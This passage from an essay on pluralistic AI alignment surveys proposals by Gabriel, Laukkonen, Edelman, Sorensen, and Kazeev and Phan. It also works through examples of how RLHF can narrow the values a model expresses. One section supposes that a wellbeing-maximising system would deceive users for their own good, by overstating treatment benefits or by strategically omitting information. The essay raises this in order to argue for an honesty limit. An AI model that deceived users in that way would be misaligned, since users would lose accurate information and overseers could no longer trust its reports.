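| Instructions | Following them literally can defeat their purpose, as King Midas found |
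| Expressed intentions | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Preferences shown in behaviour | People choose things that harm them, and adapt to deprivation |
| Informed preferences | A fully informed person can still want almost anything |
| Wellbeing | It does not settle conflicts between people |
| Moral values | People disagree about them |

He treats wellbeing more favourably than the four targets above it. He thinks disagreement about it is fairly narrow, because most people accept a core that includes health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. A system that served a person's real interests would not help her harm herself. He suggests, as a rough condition for acceptable use, that AI should be safe and should not act against human interests.

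That makes wellbeing a limit on what AI may do. Gabriel does not make it the whole aim, because theft can benefit a thief, and an AI system needs principles of justice that rule out helping him. It also needs a rule for whether to count the wellbeing of animals and people not yet born. Some things, such as the natural environment, may matter apart from anyone's wellbeing.

Since people disagree about moral principles too, Gabriel looks for a fair way of choosing them. He considers three:

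- *Overlapping consensus*: people support the same principles for different reasons. One person defends human rights because life is sacred, and another because such rights have a good record of preventing misery. But rights against violence give a system little guidance on what to pursue, while rights to goods and services give more guidance and have less support.
- *The veil of ignorance*: people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects them to favour safety and, more tentatively, human control and some priority for the worst off.
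- *Social choice*: people vote, or a procedure combines their views. Individual preferences are often inconsistent, and theorists beginning with Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow have shown that every rule for combining rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

The veil argument is clearest against a planner that assigns everyone the chemist's life because it set the weight on achievement at 0.51. A woman who might turn out to be a chemist, a nun or a mother of six has a strong reason to reject a society with room for only one of them. A maximiser can reply that she should choose whatever arrangement gives her the highest expected score, but this assumes she accepts the score. Behind the veil, she does not know her own beliefs about what makes a life good, so she cannot tell whether the planner's theory measures anything she cares about.

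Under the legitimacy argument, people are still free to adopt a fixed theory for themselves. If the sisters of a convent voted to plan their days with a system built on the Rule of St Benedict, they would not be imposing it on the lorry driver. A sister who later changed her mind would have a complaint only if she could not leave.

### Letting users and communities set the aims

In the programme that Laukkonen and colleagues call positive alignment, users and communities decide what kind of flourishing an AI system should support. A user may choose a system that simply follows instructions, or authorise one to hold her to her long-term goals. For example, a chess player might ask her system to refuse to start a new game after midnight. That refusal is guidance she has agreed to, but it would be an imposition if the developer had decided that chess players should sleep more.

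Users would not have to specify everything themselves. Developers would supply adaptable base models, and other organisations would add values to them. For example, a parent could buy a home-schooling package from an educational charity. A community could write its norms into its own module, and members who disagreed could copy and change the module or leave. Online communities could appoint councils to decide how strict the AI agents in their spaces should be. Independent auditors could check whether a model's behaviour matched the values advertised for its package.

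Laukkonen and colleagues call this arrangement *polycentric*, meaning that many legitimate centres of oversight share authority. They argue that knowledge about the good life is local and widely dispersed, so any central attempt to define it ends in paternalism or authoritarianism.

Few of these institutions exist on a large scale. The nearest examples are public consultations that Laukkonen and colleagues describe. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked a demographically representative group of 1,000 people to draft principles for a model. After training on those principles, the model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its specification for model behaviour where the public disagreed with it. The company made the final decisions and rejected some proposals, including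 one for custom political content.

An assistant that respects its user's values would not have saved the hill farmers, because the district could still close the school however much the assistant praised hill farming. To protect an option, people also need authority over some of the money. Suppose 100 hill people controlled their own share of the district's budget, 100 units. They could keep ten farms at 2 units each and support 80 people in the town at 1 unit each, which would leave ten people without support. The total score would be 400 points lower than if everyone lived in the town. Spreading the power to choose among many centres of authority would let a community make that sacrifice, but it would still have to find ten people willing to go without support.

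In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, because an AI system can do exactly what its operator intends and still serve its user badly. For example, a person may join a social network because she wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation system treats that wish as engagement, the company treats it as daily active users, and investors treat it as quarterly revenue.

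This requires a way of recording values that keeps them intact between the user and the market. Edelman and colleagues find two common methods inadequate. Lists of preferences show what people chose but not why, so a compulsion and a vocation can look the same. Written principles such as "be helpful" have too little structure. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, that principle could justify supplying them, refusing, or explaining the subject instead.

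Their alternative, *thick models of value*, limits the form of a value but leaves its content open. They compare this to grammar, which limits how sentences are formed but not what people use them to say. One such limit would count something as a value only if people regard it as part of living well, which would exclude mere means such as acquiring wealth. Under another, a new value could replace an old one only if it was an improvement, for instance because it corrected an omission.

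Moral Graph Elicitation shows how the choice of a good life could be left to people. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some first said it should tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they considered things such as whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

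The figure is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can accept a common procedure. But it comes from one country and concerns what a chatbot should say, so it does not show that people would let such a graph shape their lives.

A value's form is also harder to separate from its content than the comparison with grammar suggests. For some believers, obedience to scripture is itself part of living well, and an interviewer who reinterprets it as a concern for mentors and conscience has changed the value. Similarly, a businesswoman may love building a fortune for its own sake. Edelman and colleagues could let people contest the interviewer's interpretation, but they would then be relying on people's judgement as well as on the form.

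### Three kinds of pluralism in a model's answers

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues introduced three terms for ways a model can reflect different values. Suppose a young woman asks whether to enter a convent, and 60 per cent of thoughtful people would tell her to wait, 30 per cent to enter and 10 per cent to choose another life.

- Under *Overton pluralism*, the model sets out all three reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that people treat as open to discussion.
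- Under *steerable pluralism*, she can ask for a particular perspective, such as that of a Benedictine or of a secular careers adviser.
- Under *distributional pluralism*, the model's answers match the population. If many women asked, about 60 per cent of them would hear "wait" and about 10 per cent would hear "choose another life".

The first is usually the most useful for someone with a decision to make, although somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. The second helps a woman only if she knows which perspectives exist. The third preserves minority views across the population, but any one woman may hear only one answer, picked by chance.

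### No neutral standpoint

Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is not culturally neutral. "We cannot maintain a view from nowhere", they write, and they expect many people to find any approach to alignment unhelpful or even harmful. They want to rely on values that leave room for liberty and pluralism, although some traditions put collective stability or religious authority first. They contrast their approach with that of China, whose law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values.

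Polycentric alignment is a political doctrine, and a critic can say that it is presented as the absence of one. But it decides less for people than a single official doctrine does. Under a polycentric system, a religious believer can live by her religion's rules and use an AI system that supports them, while a dissenter under a single official doctrine has no such option. The believer cannot, however, make her neighbours follow the same rules. She may count that as a real loss, and defenders of pluralism should admit that they are asking her to bear it.

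Children are a harder case, because the freedom to leave is of little use to a girl who doesn't know of anywhere else to live. If her community also sets the values of her AI tutor, she may grow up wanting only what the community offers, and this adaptive preference would look like a free choice. Supporters of polycentric alignment therefore need at least one rule that communities cannot change, such as a guarantee that every child learns about other ways of living.

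### An objective floor beneath pluralism

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, think that many widespread preferences are harmful and should have no place in AI systems. They cite UNICEF's estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of the people surveyed said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable.

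Some of their other figures are weaker evidence. About nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections is common, but people can say that and still hate the practice. The two UNICEF figures also suggest that many parents hit their children without believing that they have to. A system that learned from what these parents do would reach a different conclusion from one that asked them what they believe.

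Most of these examples also concern what people do to others. Mill's freedom to experiment excludes injuring other people, so it gives no parent a right to hit a child. But Kazeev and Phan also discuss choices that people make for themselves, such as scrolling late into the night on products designed to hold their attention. Their example is a real difficulty for anyone who equates a good life with whatever people choose at the moment.

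One proposal is to set a minimum standard that no user or culture may lower. A system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. This standard leaves wide room for variety. The system should adapt its language and manners to the user, as well as its advice about genuine trade-offs, such as whether to put family or independence first. But it should refuse to treat bribery as acceptable on the grounds that it is a local custom.

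Kazeev and Phan argue that honesty has to be a limit because lies can benefit people. People who have too much confidence in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, and runners who overestimate themselves may train harder. A system that maximised good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. A system that maximised wellbeing under most theories would do the same, so requiring honesty rules out one of the methods it would be most likely to use. The requirement still allows honest persuasion. The school leaver who wants to be a cellist could face a year of accurate but one-sided advice in favour of bookkeeping, unless the designers counted strategic omission as dishonest, as Kazeev and Phan do.

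Kazeev and Phan reply to the charge that this floor is itself a product of Western culture. They argue that each part of it has an external benchmark, whereas no comparable test can settle which gender roles are right. Researchers can check whether a claim is accurate against the facts, and whether advice was competent against its outcomes. They can test honesty by comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities, and lawfulness by asking whether officials apply rules predictably.

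The reply works best for accuracy. Kazeev and Phan accept that competence can only be measured against a goal, and they leave the goal to the user. Predictable laws can also be cruel. The floor therefore rules out less than their examples suggest. Hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate system would have to tell parents there about the harm hitting does, but nothing in the four requirements implies that parents should care more about the harm than about obedience. That judgement has to come from elsewhere, such as a view of what children need.

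Bounds drawn from human nature supply a view of that kind. Kazeev and Phan describe their floor as "an objectivity of means, not of ends", because accurate information and predictable rules are useful for almost any goal. The floor limits how a system behaves, while the bounds limit what kinds of lives it may bring about. The difference shows in particular cases:

| Case | Objective floor | Thin bounds |
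|---|---|---|
| A lawful chess academy openly isolates a young man from his family | Allows | Rules out |
| A system overstates a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it | Rules out | Allows |
| A planner honestly and lawfully gives everyone the chemist's life | Allows | Allows |

Each catches a case the other misses, so a designer has good reason to use both. Neither stops the planner in the last row, so designers who want to keep the family man's life possible also have to protect people's power to choose.

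### Whether trained models narrow the range of values

If training already makes models express a narrower range of values than people hold, the worry about maximising is less hypothetical. Researchers often test for narrowing by putting survey questions to a model many times and comparing its answers with those of human respondents. One measure of spread is entropy. If a model gives answer $j$ with probability $p_j$, the entropy is

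$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Suppose people's answers about what matters most in a job split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent across four options, and a trained model's answers split 90, 5, 3 and 2 per cent. The entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread, is 1.85 bits for the people and 0.62 bits for the model. It would be zero for a model that always gave the same answer.

Laukkonen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sorensen and colleagues that found a change in this direction. After alignment training, models' answers had lower entropy and were less similar to the spread of human answers. Two 2023 studies, by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues, had found that models by default over-represent the views of Western, liberal and educated people. Laukkonen and colleagues also cite 2025 work that compared preferences with representative samples from several countries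 and found leading models far more homogeneous than the human populations.

Other results suggest the narrowing is not inevitable. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a model social and demographic backstories and found that it produced opinions representative of the matching groups. The model still contained the range of views, although its default answers did not show it. Training on publicly drafted principles lowered social bias, which also suggests that the content of the training matters.

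However, Santurkar and colleagues found that steering had only a limited effect on models' opinions. Kazeev and Phan cite 2025 work that found that the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses on request depend on different mechanisms. This may mean that a model can give a Benedictine's view when asked without becoming any more likely to mention convents to someone who hasn't asked.

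Low entropy is also an imperfect sign that users are losing options. A model that explained all three answers to every young woman who asked about the convent would have zero entropy, because it would give the same reply each time. A model that told each woman to do just one of the three things, in proportion to public opinion, would match the population's distribution of opinion exactly but give her much less information. Survey questions that force a model to pick one option cannot distinguish the first model from one that tells everyone to wait.

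There is also a mathematical reason to expect narrowing when training pushes hard on a single score. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer $y$ with probability

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability before training, $r(y)$ is the answer's score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take again the raters who split 51 to 49 in favour of law over music, and suppose that the model at first recommends the two equally often. A standard way of turning ratings into scores gives law an advantage of $\ln(51/49)$, about 0.04. The results depend on the penalty:

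| Strength of penalty ($\beta$) | Share of answers that recommend law |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

The raters are almost evenly divided in every row, but as the penalty approaches zero, the model recommends law every time, just as a planner with a weight of 0.51 gives everybody the chemist's life. Training models to raise their scores on a measure such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark would similarly push their advice about how to live toward a single answer.

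This is the closest link between the evidence on models and a system that maximises wellbeing. It makes it more plausible that strongly optimising one score reduces variety even when nobody intends it. The survey results add less because they measure answers rather than how people live. The studies from 2023 and 2024 also tested models that are now several generations old.

Even so, advice alone can remove a way of life if enough people follow it. Suppose a convent needs three new members a year to survive and usually gets four. If mild discouragement from a popular model leads two of the four not to join, the convent will eventually close, and the option will disappear even for women who never used the model. To find out whether anything like this is happening, researchers would have to follow people who use such advice and people who do not, and compare the range of lives in each group.
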